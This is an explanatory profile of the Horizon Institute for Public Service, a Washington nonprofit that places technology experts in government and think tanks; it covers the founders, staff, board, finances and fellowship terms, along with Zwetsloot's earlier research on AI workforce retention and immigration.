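# The leadership of the Horizon Institute for Public Service: Remco Zwetsloot, Joan Gass and senior staff

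## What the Horizon Institute does and who runs it

The Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon) is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C. It trains people with expertise in artificial intelligence, biotechnology and other new technologies, and pays them to work for a year or two in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Remco Zwetsloot and Joan Gass founded it in 2022 and still run it. In 2024 Horizon took in $13.1 million, spent $5.2 million and finished the year with $20.0 million in assets, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of the institute's tax filings.

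Horizon grew out of a small circle of institutions. Zwetsloot came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that opened in 2019. CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, also paid for Horizon's first class of fellows. It has long had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Part of that movement prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI, and Horizon's critics object mainly to this connection.

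### How the fellowship works

Horizon's main programme is the Horizon Fellowship. The organisation also runs career workshops, one-to-one advising, a career website and, since 2025, the Career Accelerator, a part-time remote course whose participants can receive up to $100,000 each to support a move into AI policy.

Applicants to the fellowship choose between an executive branch track, a Congress track and a think tank track, which has a junior version for recent graduates. According to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, the call for applications, they need expertise in a technology but no policy experience, and can show that expertise through coursework, jobs, research or deep self-study. The latest round drew well over 1,000 applications, according to a job advertisement from January 2026, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Talent)*.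 Horizon planned to train and place 35 fellows in 2026, its largest class, so if that round produced the class, fewer than one applicant in 28 got in.

Those who get in start with about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training, which they can fit around a job or a degree. Zwetsloot said in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that the training covers who the players in Washington are, how to be effective among them, and how to write for policymakers, and that it includes talks from people who have worked there for years.

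The next stage is matching, which ran through April and May in the 2026 cycle. Horizon introduces each fellow to possible host organisations within the chosen track, the two sides discuss what they want, and a placement goes ahead only if both agree. Most fellows choose between two or more offers, according to a Horizon fellowship advertisement.

The fellow then works full time for the host for one or two years, and can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in government, or the reverse. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* profiles a biosecurity graduate who was to begin at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, before moving to the executive branch. The cycle is long. The application deadline for the most recent round was 30 August, and fellows were asked to be able to start work by August 2027, according to a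 notice at Rutgers.

Horizon pays the fellows' salaries, rather than the host. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Grantable now lists salaries of $113,000 and $75,000, plus $15,000 towards health care, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for relocation. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the salaries are deliberately modest by technology industry standards. Horizon wants fellows to stay in public service, and a much higher salary would attract people who would not later accept government pay.

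Fellows and their hosts decide together what the fellows will work on. By late 2023, fellows had audited AI tools for equity, studied technology infrastructure in Africa and mapped biotechnology research in Russia. Horizon has the most influence earlier, when it chooses whom to admit, what to teach them and which hosts to introduce them to. Anyone assessing whether Horizon steers policy needs to consider those choices as well as the tasks fellows later receive.

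Horizon reports that every fellow so far has found a placement. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors and recommends Horizon to them, gives the same 100% figure in its evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The fellows and policy staff it interviewed spoke well of Horizon's ability to secure good posts. The placement rate does not measure how useful fellows are once they arrive, and at the time of the evaluation Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

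### The legal footing of placements

People paid by a private nonprofit need a legal basis to work inside the US government, and that basis differs by branch. For federal agencies, a common route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets people from universities, nonprofits and other bodies serve temporarily in an agency. The Act covers executive agencies and a few bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress. It does not cover the personal offices of senators and representatives, where House and Senate ethics rules govern when an outside organisation may pay a fellow and on what conditions. So not all of Horizon's government fellows serve under the 1970 Act. Fellows at think tanks need neither authority because they work for private organisations.

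Tax filings partly show how the money reaches fellows. Horizon's 2024 payroll included one fellow, Michael Jacob, who earned $120,956 and whose term ended that December. Horizon has also sent money through other organizations that run their own fellowships. The *Horizon Institute for Public Service* page on Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists a "fellowship grant" of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists and another of $240,000 to the TechCongress Foundation, both apparently from 2023. In 2024 Horizon's total grantmaking fell by 86.5%, to $147,000. The totals suggest that Horizon may at first have relied on partners with existing arrangements and then moved more fellows onto its own payroll.

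### The two directors

Zwetsloot and Gass are now co-executive directors, according to fundsforNGOs' profile *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2 June 2026).

They began with different titles. The 2022 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists Zwetsloot as executive director and president, and Gass as managing director and treasurer. Charity Navigator lists the same titles for 2023, and Grantable lists them for 2024. The titles therefore changed after the period covered by the 2024 return and no later than June 2026. Older descriptions of Zwetsloot as the sole executive director were correct when they appeared. The Org's *Remco Zwetsloot* still gives the old title, although its page on Gass gives the new one.

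The new title probably changed little in practice, because the founders seem to have been near-equals from the start. They have received the same pay every year: $33,750 each in 2022 (about three months' pay at the 2023 rate), $135,692 in 2023 and $175,000 in 2024. Both also sat on the first board.

How they divide the work is less clear. Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had studied the AI workforce at CSET, ran the fellowship as a trial inside Open Philanthropy before Horizon existed, and answered the Chronicle's questions about policy and donors in 2023. Gass was treasurer and signed the 2022 tax return, which lists her as Horizon's principal officer. This fits a common arrangement in which one founder handles the programme's substance and makes its case in public, while the other handles management and money. But formal offices are weak evidence of who does what from day to day, and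 their shared title may mean that the division has since changed.

### Joan Gass's career

Zwetsloot came to Horizon from research and Gass from management. Gass has a bachelor's degree from Yale, a master's in public administration with a focus on international development from the Harvard Kennedy School, and an MBA from Stanford.

Gass's early work was in business and development. Good Food Institute's *Joan Gass*, a biography from her time as managing director, says she co-founded an education nonprofit in Uganda and helped the consultancy Bain & Company open its office in Nigeria. The Org's *Joan Gass* says she was a senior associate consultant at Bain and mentions work in the public sector, private equity and financial services. It also says she led a pilot programme at Educate!, an education organisation, that cut costs significantly and allowed it to expand. Educate! works in Uganda,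 but neither biography identifies it as the nonprofit she co-founded, and the two may be different organisations.

Gass then worked in effective altruism, as managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups and runs its conferences, and as head of groups at Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre. This part of her career bears most directly on the later dispute, because she had held a senior post in one of the movement's central organisations, whereas Open Philanthropy's link to Horizon is as a donor. Her career is evidence of her background and contacts, but it cannot establish whether they affect which fellows Horizon chooses or what it teaches them.

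According to her biography at the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to meat, she specialises in helping organisations grow. Horizon had two employees in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

### Senior staff

The most recent tax return that includes names covers 2024 and lists four senior employees below the founders. The earlier titles in the table come from Cause IQ, whose staff list dates from 2024.

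| Name | Title in the 2024 return | Pay in 2024 | Earlier title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia Brown-Heidenreich | Senior advisor | $125,000 | Chief of staff |
| Mikaela Saccoccio | Director of programs and events | $116,000 | None found |
| Darius Meissner | Senior program director | $104,542 | Director of content |
| Ryan Remmel | Director of talent | $103,747 | Same title |

Meissner and Saccoccio held the two senior programme posts. The return does not list earlier employers, so it does not show whether either came from CSET, as Zwetsloot did. Nobody listed has an operations title; the closest is Brown-Heidenreich's former post as chief of staff.

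Remmel's path is better documented. The Org's *Ryan Remmel* gives June 2023 as the start of Remmel's talent post and lists earlier work at the think tank Institute for Progress, in the Department of Health and Human Services' global affairs office, and in Representative Anna Eshoo's office. Remmel also spent two years at Georgetown, at the medical center's Center for Global Health Science and Security rather than at CSET.

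The talent team does much of the candidate selection for Horizon's programmes. Horizon's January 2026 advertisement for a programme director in talent describes thousands of applications to screen each year, hundreds of one-to-one interviews, and a database of hundreds of organisations and individuals whom Horizon asks to suggest candidates. The director would also train colleagues to grade applications consistently and would send strong candidates to the Horizon programme that suits them best.

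The 2024 list may not match the staff of December 2026. The same advertisement mentions a director of communications, who is not on the 2024 list, and leaves unclear how the new job relates to Remmel's. A second advertisement from that month, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), describes staff capacity as the biggest obstacle to expanding the fellowship, so further hiring is likely.

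### The board and the advisers

A nonprofit's board is legally responsible for it and can replace its executives. Horizon's first board provided little outside check on the founders. Its three voting members were Zwetsloot, Gass and Helen Toner, a CSET researcher who served as unpaid secretary. The 2022 return listed only one of the three as independent and reported no audit committee. The board did, however, have a conflict-of-interest policy that each member signed every year, and Horizon applied conflict rules when selecting fellows.

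Toner left in November 2023, the same month she left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Nothing in the filings links the two departures. By 2024 the unpaid members were Josh Wentzel, the secretary, and three directors, Nick Allardice, Caroline Mehl and Andrew Weber. If the founders kept their votes, outsiders now outnumber them four to two, a considerable change from the first year.

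Cause IQ also lists Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's science adviser in 2025, as a board member, but the entry is probably wrong. When Trump nominated him to lead the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Senate Commerce Committee asked for every position he had held as a director, trustee or consultant of any institution. Kratsios listed the board of the Foundation for American Innovation and even a seat on a research advisory board at the University of Oklahoma, but not Horizon. Some doubt remains because the 2023 return reported five unpaid officers and directors, according to Lucido's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, and Charity Navigator names only three of them. Mehl and Weber would account for the other two if they had joined by then.

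Horizon also has an advisory board, whose members lend experience and reputation but do not govern. Founders Pledge calls the board "high-powered" and bipartisan, and fundsforNGOs describes its members as people with experience in government, national security and technology policy, but neither names them. It is uncertain whether or when Jason Matheny sat on the board. Matheny was CSET's founding director and has led the RAND Corporation since July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy site. RAND is one of the think tanks that have hosted Horizon fellows, so if Matheny was on the board while leading RAND, the head of a host organisation was advising Horizon.

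## Zwetsloot's research on AI workers and immigration, 2018 to 2021

Before Horizon, Zwetsloot spent about three years at CSET studying where the United States gets its AI researchers and whether they stay. He found that most foreigners who earned AI doctorates at US universities remained in the country, and he recommended making it easier for them to stay. Almost all of his data predates 2020, and US policy has since moved toward making it harder.

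### From political science to CSET

Zwetsloot earned a bachelor's degree at University College Roosevelt in the Netherlands, then master's degrees in international relations at Oxford and political science at Yale. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he was working on a political science doctorate, with little connection to technology, when he became convinced that AI might have a big impact on society.

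By 2018 Zwetsloot had changed subject. In May he ran a two-week research bootcamp at Yale on arms control and arms races, and in July he expanded its readings into *Syllabus* (2018), a guide to AI and international security. Much of the guide covers standard work on bargaining, deterrence and treaty verification, most of which never mentions AI. He thought these readings were highly relevant for anyone who believes that avoiding catastrophic risks from AI will take international cooperation. He also assigned three chapters of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines more capable than people, so he knew Bostrom's argument before he joined CSET.

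Sources differ on what came next. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months "after my PhD", but The Org dates that job to 2018, before he had a doctorate. In February 2019, the author note to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* still described him as a doctoral student at Yale. He was completing a doctorate at Oxford when the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, announced his appointment in October 2021. Most likely he left Yale with a master's degree, continued his doctorate at Oxford and finished it after October 2021. The Org now lists the Oxford degree.

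Zwetsloot was on the founding team when CSET opened in January 2019. He launched its research on AI and semiconductor workers and led a group of analysts who produced more than a dozen reports. He also helped hire staff, which later led him to the fellowship.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The 2019 essay in Lawfare, a national security site, is the clearest early evidence of how Zwetsloot thought about AI risk. He wrote it with Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Analysts at the time usually sorted the risks into misuse, where people use AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that these categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means examining how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives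 affect the way people build and use it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated the idea with Europe's railways before the First World War. Because train schedules interlocked, governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped cause the war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. The two suggested that AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. They added that it was not yet clear how plausible this scenario was.

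Their example of incentives causing an apparent accident was a fatal crash in 2018 involving an Uber self-driving car. Early commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they worried that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

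In the essay, Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended bringing social scientists and historians into AI policy, and working on shared norms and institutions, since one company or country often cannot remove a structural risk alone. They gave little detail about what those institutions would do. They thought the biggest obstacle to domestic regulation was usually "a lack of resources and competency on the part of regulatory bodies", which is close to the problem Horizon later set out to address.

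The essay shows that Zwetsloot took large-scale risks from AI seriously in 2019 and attributed many of them to competition and weak institutions. It discusses monopolies, job losses, privacy and nuclear war, but does not mention human extinction. Because he wrote it with Dafoe, it is weaker evidence of his own views, then or later. He kept developing the idea. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, takes many of its points from one of his talks.

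The essay is in some tension with Zwetsloot's work at CSET. It treats competition between countries as a source of danger, while he told the Chronicle that his CSET team asked how to get the people "necessary for the U.S. to lead in A.I." Someone could hold both views if they thought, for example, that a country with a secure lead can more easily be cautious. But figures on who stays in the United States don't show whether a larger American lead makes the world safer.

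### How many AI graduates stayed

*Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, by Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, set out a research agenda in September 2019. That December, Zwetsloot, James Dunham, Zachary Arnold and Tina Huang published *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, a CSET report on how many foreign AI graduates stayed in the country, what influenced their decision and what the government could do about it. They collected the career histories of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates from US universities, analysed 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals and drew on several surveys.

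About 90% of the foreign PhD graduates took a first job in the United States, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. The stay rate was above 90% for graduates from Taiwan, India, Iran and China, and around 75% for Europeans. Fewer than one in five of those who left went to China. The team found no sign that retention had fallen, although many people in Washington believed it had.

These rates apply only to people with doctorates. The report estimated that US universities were producing about 3,000 foreign PhD graduates a year in AI-related fields and 44,000 foreign master's graduates. No government survey tracked what the master's graduates did next. In an article for a general audience, *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?*, Zwetsloot proposed closing this gap by extending the National Science Foundation's annual surveys to master's students.

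The report's recommendations rest on a forecast. The stay rate had held even though immigration obstacles had been growing for two decades, and one study put the green card wait for a newly sponsored Indian AI PhD graduate at around 50 years. Zwetsloot and his co-authors argued that the United States could no longer count on this, because other countries were now investing in AI and recruiting the same people. The US share of funding deals for AI startups had dropped from over 70% in 2013 to 40% in 2018. The forecast is reasonable, but the report has more direct evidence that immigration rules affected which jobs graduates took. Among those who went into the private sector, more than 40% of Americans worked at small companies, compared with less than 20% of foreigners, and startups often found it too expensive to sponsor a visa.

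The authors' main proposals were:

- write Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work temporarily on a student visa, into law
- create a visa for entrepreneurs and a direct route from study to work
- remove the numerical caps on green cards for graduates in demand

They also took the risk of technology transfer to China seriously. They suggested a task force across government agencies, more open-source intelligence and possibly a disclosure law for foreign talent recruitment, rather than broad restrictions. The dispute over how to handle this risk has continued. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, cites a September 2025 report in which a House committee accused the Defense Department of failing to protect the research it funds.

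Later evidence supports the finding on retention, at least for established researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The loss was greater than the count implies, because the ten included Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

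### Why planning to stay differs from staying

Zwetsloot's next study, *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020), covered far more people but relied on a weaker measure, their stated intentions. It used the Survey of Earned Doctorates, which asks everyone who completes a PhD at a US university, around 55,000 people a year, where they intend to live in the year after graduation. About 92% answer. In 2017, the share of foreign graduates who planned to stay was 87% in computer science, 85% in engineering and 69% in agriculture. Between 2000 and 2017, the rate held steady or rose slightly in all seven fields of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in the study. The brief is descriptive and recommends no immigration policy.

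An intention-to-stay rate is based on graduates' plans for one year, made around graduation, while an observed stay rate measures how many are actually in the country at some later date. The two can differ because a graduate who planned to stay may lose a visa, get a better offer abroad or go home to family, and one who planned to leave may stay or come back.

The rates in the 2020 brief can be compared with those in a later CSET brief on observed stays. The Register, a technology news site, reported the later brief's main figures, which cover people who graduated between 2000 and 2015 and were living in the United States in February 2017. The first column below averages the 2020 brief's country rates, weighted by the number of graduates.

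| Origin of STEM PhD graduates | Planned to stay (graduated 2000–2017) | Still in the US in February 2017 (graduated 2000–2015) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 90% | 90% |
| India | 91% | 87% |
| All other foreign countries | 73% | 66% |
| All foreign graduates | 81% | 77% |

The periods do not match exactly, so small differences mean little. Stated plans were still a good guide to the totals, as Zwetsloot and colleagues had argued, with the largest gap among graduates from countries other than China and India. The rates for China match, but some individuals may not have followed their plans. If 90 of 100 graduates intended to stay, but five of them left and five of the other ten stayed, the observed rate would still be 90%.

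The number of graduates planning to leave can rise even while the share planning to stay remains high. From 2000 to 2005, an average of 2,740 Chinese citizens a year earned STEM doctorates in the United States, and 95% planned to stay, leaving about 140 who did not. From 2012 to 2017, there were 4,646 a year and 87% planned to stay, leaving about 600, more than four times as many. The people who worried about a "reverse brain drain" were therefore responding to a real change, even if Zwetsloot was right that most graduates wanted to stay. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, a more recent commentary, describes a growing number of graduates leaving, which could also happen without a fall in the stay rate.

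A more serious limit of stay rates is that they count only people who came and graduated, while the restrictions of 2025 also affect whether people come at all. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025), in *Brain Freeze*, describe new federal policies meant to cut the flow of foreign students sharply, and consider a lasting one-third fall in foreign STEM graduates. A fall of that size would reduce the Chinese figures for 2012 to 2017 to 3,097 graduates a year. Even if all of them stayed, that would be fewer than the about 4,042 who planned to stay before. Zwetsloot's finding could therefore remain true while the country lost much of the workforce he was writing about.

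Signs of this appeared before 2025. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, researchers of Chinese origin rose from 29% of the authors sampled at NeurIPS in 2019 to nearly half in 2022. Over the same period, the share of authors working at US institutions fell from 59% to 42%, and the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. More of the best Chinese researchers seem to have stayed in China from the start.

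### Where AI researchers said they would move

Zwetsloot also helped survey researchers about their plans in September and October 2019. The results appeared in *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021). The team, which included Dafoe and the political scientist Baobao Zhang, contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading AI conference, and 524 (17%) completed the survey.

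Respondents picked the countries they had a greater than 25% chance of moving to within three years. Among those living outside the United States, 58% chose it, followed by the United Kingdom (35%), Canada (28%), Switzerland (25%) and France (16%). China attracted few people overall, but 53% of those who had earned their first degree there considered returning.

When asked what mattered in a move, 91% of respondents named professional opportunities, 79% named lifestyle and culture, and 47% named the ease of immigration to the new country or the incentives it offered. In a separate question about serious problems for AI research in the country where they worked, 69% of respondents in the United States selected visa and immigration problems, compared with 44% in the United Kingdom and 29% in Canada. Between 10% and 18% selected them in each of China, Germany, France and Switzerland.

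The 69% figure includes American citizens who were judging the situation of their foreign colleagues, but foreigners also reported problems themselves. In CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, a 2020 survey of people with AI doctorates from top US programmes, 60% of non-citizens reported significant problems with the US immigration system. Of the non-citizens living elsewhere, 12% reported such problems in their country of residence. Visa reform would not have kept everyone who chose to leave the United States. Of that group, 33% called the US immigration system highly relevant to their decision, while 58% named jobs abroad and 57% family and friends.

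Stated preferences also cannot show how many people will move. Respondents could tick several countries, and needed only a better than one-in-four chance of moving to a country to tick it. If everyone in the 58% had a chance just above one in four, only about 15% of respondents outside the United States would be expected to arrive. The survey did not test whether respondents could get a job or a visa. The sample included only 21 people known to live in China. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics, and their work was cited less, although Zwetsloot and colleagues did not consider the bias worrying overall.

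The answers are now seven years old. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that opportunities to do leading AI research in China used to be limited, but Chinese companies and universities have since caught up rapidly. Because researchers named professional opportunities more often than any other factor, China would probably do better in a repeat of the survey today. The United States might do worse. *America's Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025), published by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, describes a federal decision to cut funding and revoke foreign researchers' visas.

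### Chinese and American doctorates

Zwetsloot's reports on retention concerned foreigners trained in America. In *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*, Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues (2021) compared how many scientists the US and China train. Using official graduation data, they found that US universities awarded twice as many STEM doctorates as Chinese ones in 2000 (18,289 against 9,038). China had overtaken the US by 2007 and led by 49,498 to 33,759 in 2019.

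They projected that China would produce 77,179 STEM doctoral graduates in 2025 and the United States 39,959. They based the Chinese figure on the 83,134 students who started STEM doctorates there in 2019, because China had produced about 93 graduates for every 100 students who started six years earlier. The United States publishes no equivalent count of starting students, so the team assumed that its output would keep growing by 2.85% a year, the recent growth rate of new enrolments. Without foreign students, the projected US total was 23,256, less than a third of China's.

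The 2019 comparison depends on how STEM is defined. The United States was still slightly ahead that year if STEM excludes medicine and includes the social sciences, which are more popular in America. China led the 2025 projection under every definition Zwetsloot and his co-authors tried. Quality is harder to compare. About 45% of China's PhD graduates came from its most elite universities, but the researchers also cited studies in which a majority of Chinese PhD graduates ended up in jobs with little or no research. They also warned that rapid growth might harm teaching and lower completion rates.

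Newer figures confirm the direction of the forecast but not its size. Voronoi's *China is Now Churning Out More PhD STEM Grads Than the U.S*, a chart based on official statistics, shows China awarding more than 50,000 STEM doctorates in 2022. Zwetsloot's team had projected 55,396. The two series probably use different definitions, because China's output more than doubles after 2007 in the chart but not in the CSET data. ITIF also found that China's doctorate numbers were still growing faster than America's.

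The brief ends with a call for more research. Two months later, Zwetsloot made the policy case in a CSIS paper, *Winning the Tech Talent Competition* (2021), arguing that the United States will not stay ahead of China without reforming STEM immigration. The United States cannot easily match the number of scientists China trains, so on this argument its advantage lies in attracting people from the rest of the world. Four years later, ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand* (2025) still recommended faster green cards for foreign STEM graduates, much as Zwetsloot and his co-authors had in 2019.

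## Founding Horizon and the case made for it, 2021 to 2026

While studying the AI workforce at CSET, Zwetsloot also helped the think tank hire staff. In 2019 he met many people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was "really risky", he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He thought government as a whole was missing out on such technical people in the same way. He tried to advise them and introduce them to others, but he knew of very few programmes that would train them.

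### The trial inside Open Philanthropy

Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity for one. Open Philanthropy, which he knew as CSET's main funder, agreed to house a fellowship on a trial basis, and by his account he ran it independently. Open Philanthropy called for applications by 15 September 2021, offering training, help finding a host organisation and a funded placement of six or twelve months.

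In its call, Open Philanthropy gave a different reason for the programme from the one Zwetsloot later gave the Chronicle. It wrote that managing the long-term effects of technologies such as AI and biotechnology was one of its top priorities, and that it wanted people interested in its priority areas to try out policy work. Zwetsloot complained that employers could not easily take on technical people, whatever those people cared about. One programme can serve both aims, but recruiting people who share a funder's interests is narrower than filling a skills gap. In its call for the 2027 class, Horizon asks for expertise in a technology and does not mention long-term effects.

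Open Philanthropy had good reason to expect demand from hosts. TechCongress, an existing fellowship for technologists, received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020. In 2019, 100 offices were interested in 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). These numbers support Zwetsloot's view that there were too few such programmes. They are weaker evidence of how highly the offices valued the expertise, because a fellow paid by someone else costs an office little.

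Fifteen people started placements in 2022, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. According to Open Philanthropy's class list, ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Some were the kind of people Zwetsloot had in mind. Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked at Nvidia, joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office, and Matt O'Shaughnessy went from a machine learning doctorate to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Others already had policy experience. Joseph Keller had been a senior director of congressional and federal relations at the American Psychological Association and had held an AAAS fellowship. Krystal Jackson had been a fellow in the same CSET project that now hosted her.

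Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for this class, or just under $200,000 per fellow. Zwetsloot said the plan was always to set up a separate organisation with several funders, and that one cycle convinced him that policy organisations wanted the fellows and enough talented people wanted to apply. Horizon opened in 2022, while the first fellows were still in their placements. By then the founders knew that people would apply and hosts would make offers, but not how useful the fellows would be or whether they would stay.

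When the Chronicle asked for highlights a year later, Zwetsloot named a fellow who had helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free home COVID tests and masks. The fellow, probably Katarina Watney, the only member of the class at that department, had worked in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. Zwetsloot expected most of the benefits to be more nebulous and to take longer.

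### The argument for a nonprofit

Zwetsloot has made most of the public case for Horizon. Gass's biography at the Good Food Institute describes Horizon as building "pathways into public service careers for emerging technology experts" and mentions her enthusiasm for the social benefits of biotechnology, but contains no argument for Horizon's model.

Zwetsloot argues that society cannot rely on companies alone to govern technologies that affect so many people. He says government has to help steer these technologies and deal with their effects because public servants are accountable to the public. This does not commit him to more regulation. Founders Pledge points out in its evaluation of Horizon that better-informed officials could avoid regulating too much as well as too little. Someone who wants little regulation of AI could still want officials to understand it.

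He then argues that government lacks the independent expertise to do this job. The usual evidence is a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in North America go into government. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, used the figure to promote its own fellowship. Founders Pledge gives a similar figure and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's remark that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. The shortage is real, but the 1% figure is a poor measure of what a fellowship could fix. Many new AI PhDs are foreign citizens, who cannot take most federal jobs. A doctorate is also only one sign of expertise, and most fellows in Horizon's first class did not have one in AI.

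Zwetsloot says low pay only partly explains the shortage, because many technical people want to contribute anyway. He thinks the larger obstacle is cultural. AI engineers in Silicon Valley and biotech entrepreneurs in Boston use different professional language from government hiring managers, and people who would like to work together never meet. A nonprofit with "a foot in both worlds" can introduce them and translate. He told the Chronicle that someone had recently compared Horizon to a dating app, though he thought there was more to it than that.

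In *Launchpad*, a Horizon newsletter that began in May 2026, Zwetsloot gave an example of the gap. While he was briefly at OpenAI in 2018, a colleague asked at lunch why everyone acted as if policy were so complicated. Zwetsloot raised the scenario of an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong target. The colleague suggested that the United States and China could sign a contract requiring whoever accidentally sank an aircraft carrier to pay $5 billion.

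Founders Pledge puts more emphasis on the federal hiring process, which is slow and hard to navigate, and on federal pay, which is much lower for technologists than industry pay. If these are the main obstacles, introductions will help less than Zwetsloot's account implies. A fellow avoids the hiring system for a year or two while Horizon pays the salary, but still has to go through it to get a permanent federal job.

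Engineers don't need to know the right policy to do any of this. In his May 2026 post *You're probably underestimating what you can contribute*, Zwetsloot passed on a colleague's advice that a congressional staffer's job is to "mobilize expertise" rather than to be the expert. He wants newcomers to become "consciously incompetent", so that they know what they don't know and can quickly find people who do. He also said they should decide what they want to be different by the end of their time in Washington, because people can spend two years there responding to whatever comes in without changing anything. ChinaTalk, the podcast on which he made these remarks, lists ambition and humility as the fellowship's selection criteria. The advice to set goals is slightly at odds with Horizon's description of fellows as staff whose hosts fully direct their work, although plenty of good staffers pursue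 a goal within their office's agenda.

The best objection to Horizon's model comes from Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who now leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank. In an interview with Zwetsloot for Launchpad, Chilson argued that moving into policy used to require engineers to give up so much that those who were optimistic or neutral about technology stayed in industry, while the pessimists left for policy. Engineers also tend to treat a law like code that runs as written, but attorneys general, courts and company compliance officers each interpret it, with different motives from the people who drafted it. Chilson's main example was net neutrality, which began as the modest, widely shared idea that broadband companies should not control what their customers see and ended in a fight over whether to put the internet under rules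 written for telephones.

Zwetsloot called it "very fair" to say that bringing technical people into policy is not good in itself. Chilson replied that Horizon helps reduce the problem. He was talking to Horizon's director and was due to speak at one of its events, so his praise is weaker evidence than his objection. Training can teach an engineer how agencies and courts apply a law, but it is less likely to change which engineers apply for it.

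### Salaries as a filter

Zwetsloot wanted Horizon's salaries to be high enough that pay would not give a good candidate a reason to say no, but low enough to put off people who would not later work for the government. Accepting modest pay for a year or two is a simple test of whether someone would accept it for longer.

Pay has risen since he gave this explanation in 2023. The 2026 figures below come from Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*. The 2027 figures come from Horizon's latest call, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The last row shows a separate programme for experienced people, described in Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026). All figures exclude stipends.

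| Programme | Junior fellows | Fellows | Senior fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship, 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | None |
| Horizon Fellowship, 2026 class | $75,000 | $113,000 | None |
| Horizon Fellowship, 2027 class | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000+ |
| AI Rapid Response Fellowship, 2026 | None | $170,000–$200,000+ | $250,000+ |

The standard salary in the main fellowship rose 24% between 2023 and the 2027 class, which is still compatible with Zwetsloot's reasoning. The Rapid Response salaries are harder to reconcile with it. The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, so a senior fellow on $250,000 would have to take a large pay cut to stay in most career posts. Horizon probably cares less about whether these fellows become career officials, because it is recruiting them to help quickly with a pressing problem.

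Modest pay selects people who badly want to work in policy, whether they are committed to public service in general or to one cause, such as preventing an AI catastrophe. Zwetsloot did not discuss this limitation. The selection effect that Chilson described could therefore persist even if Horizon sets its salaries well.

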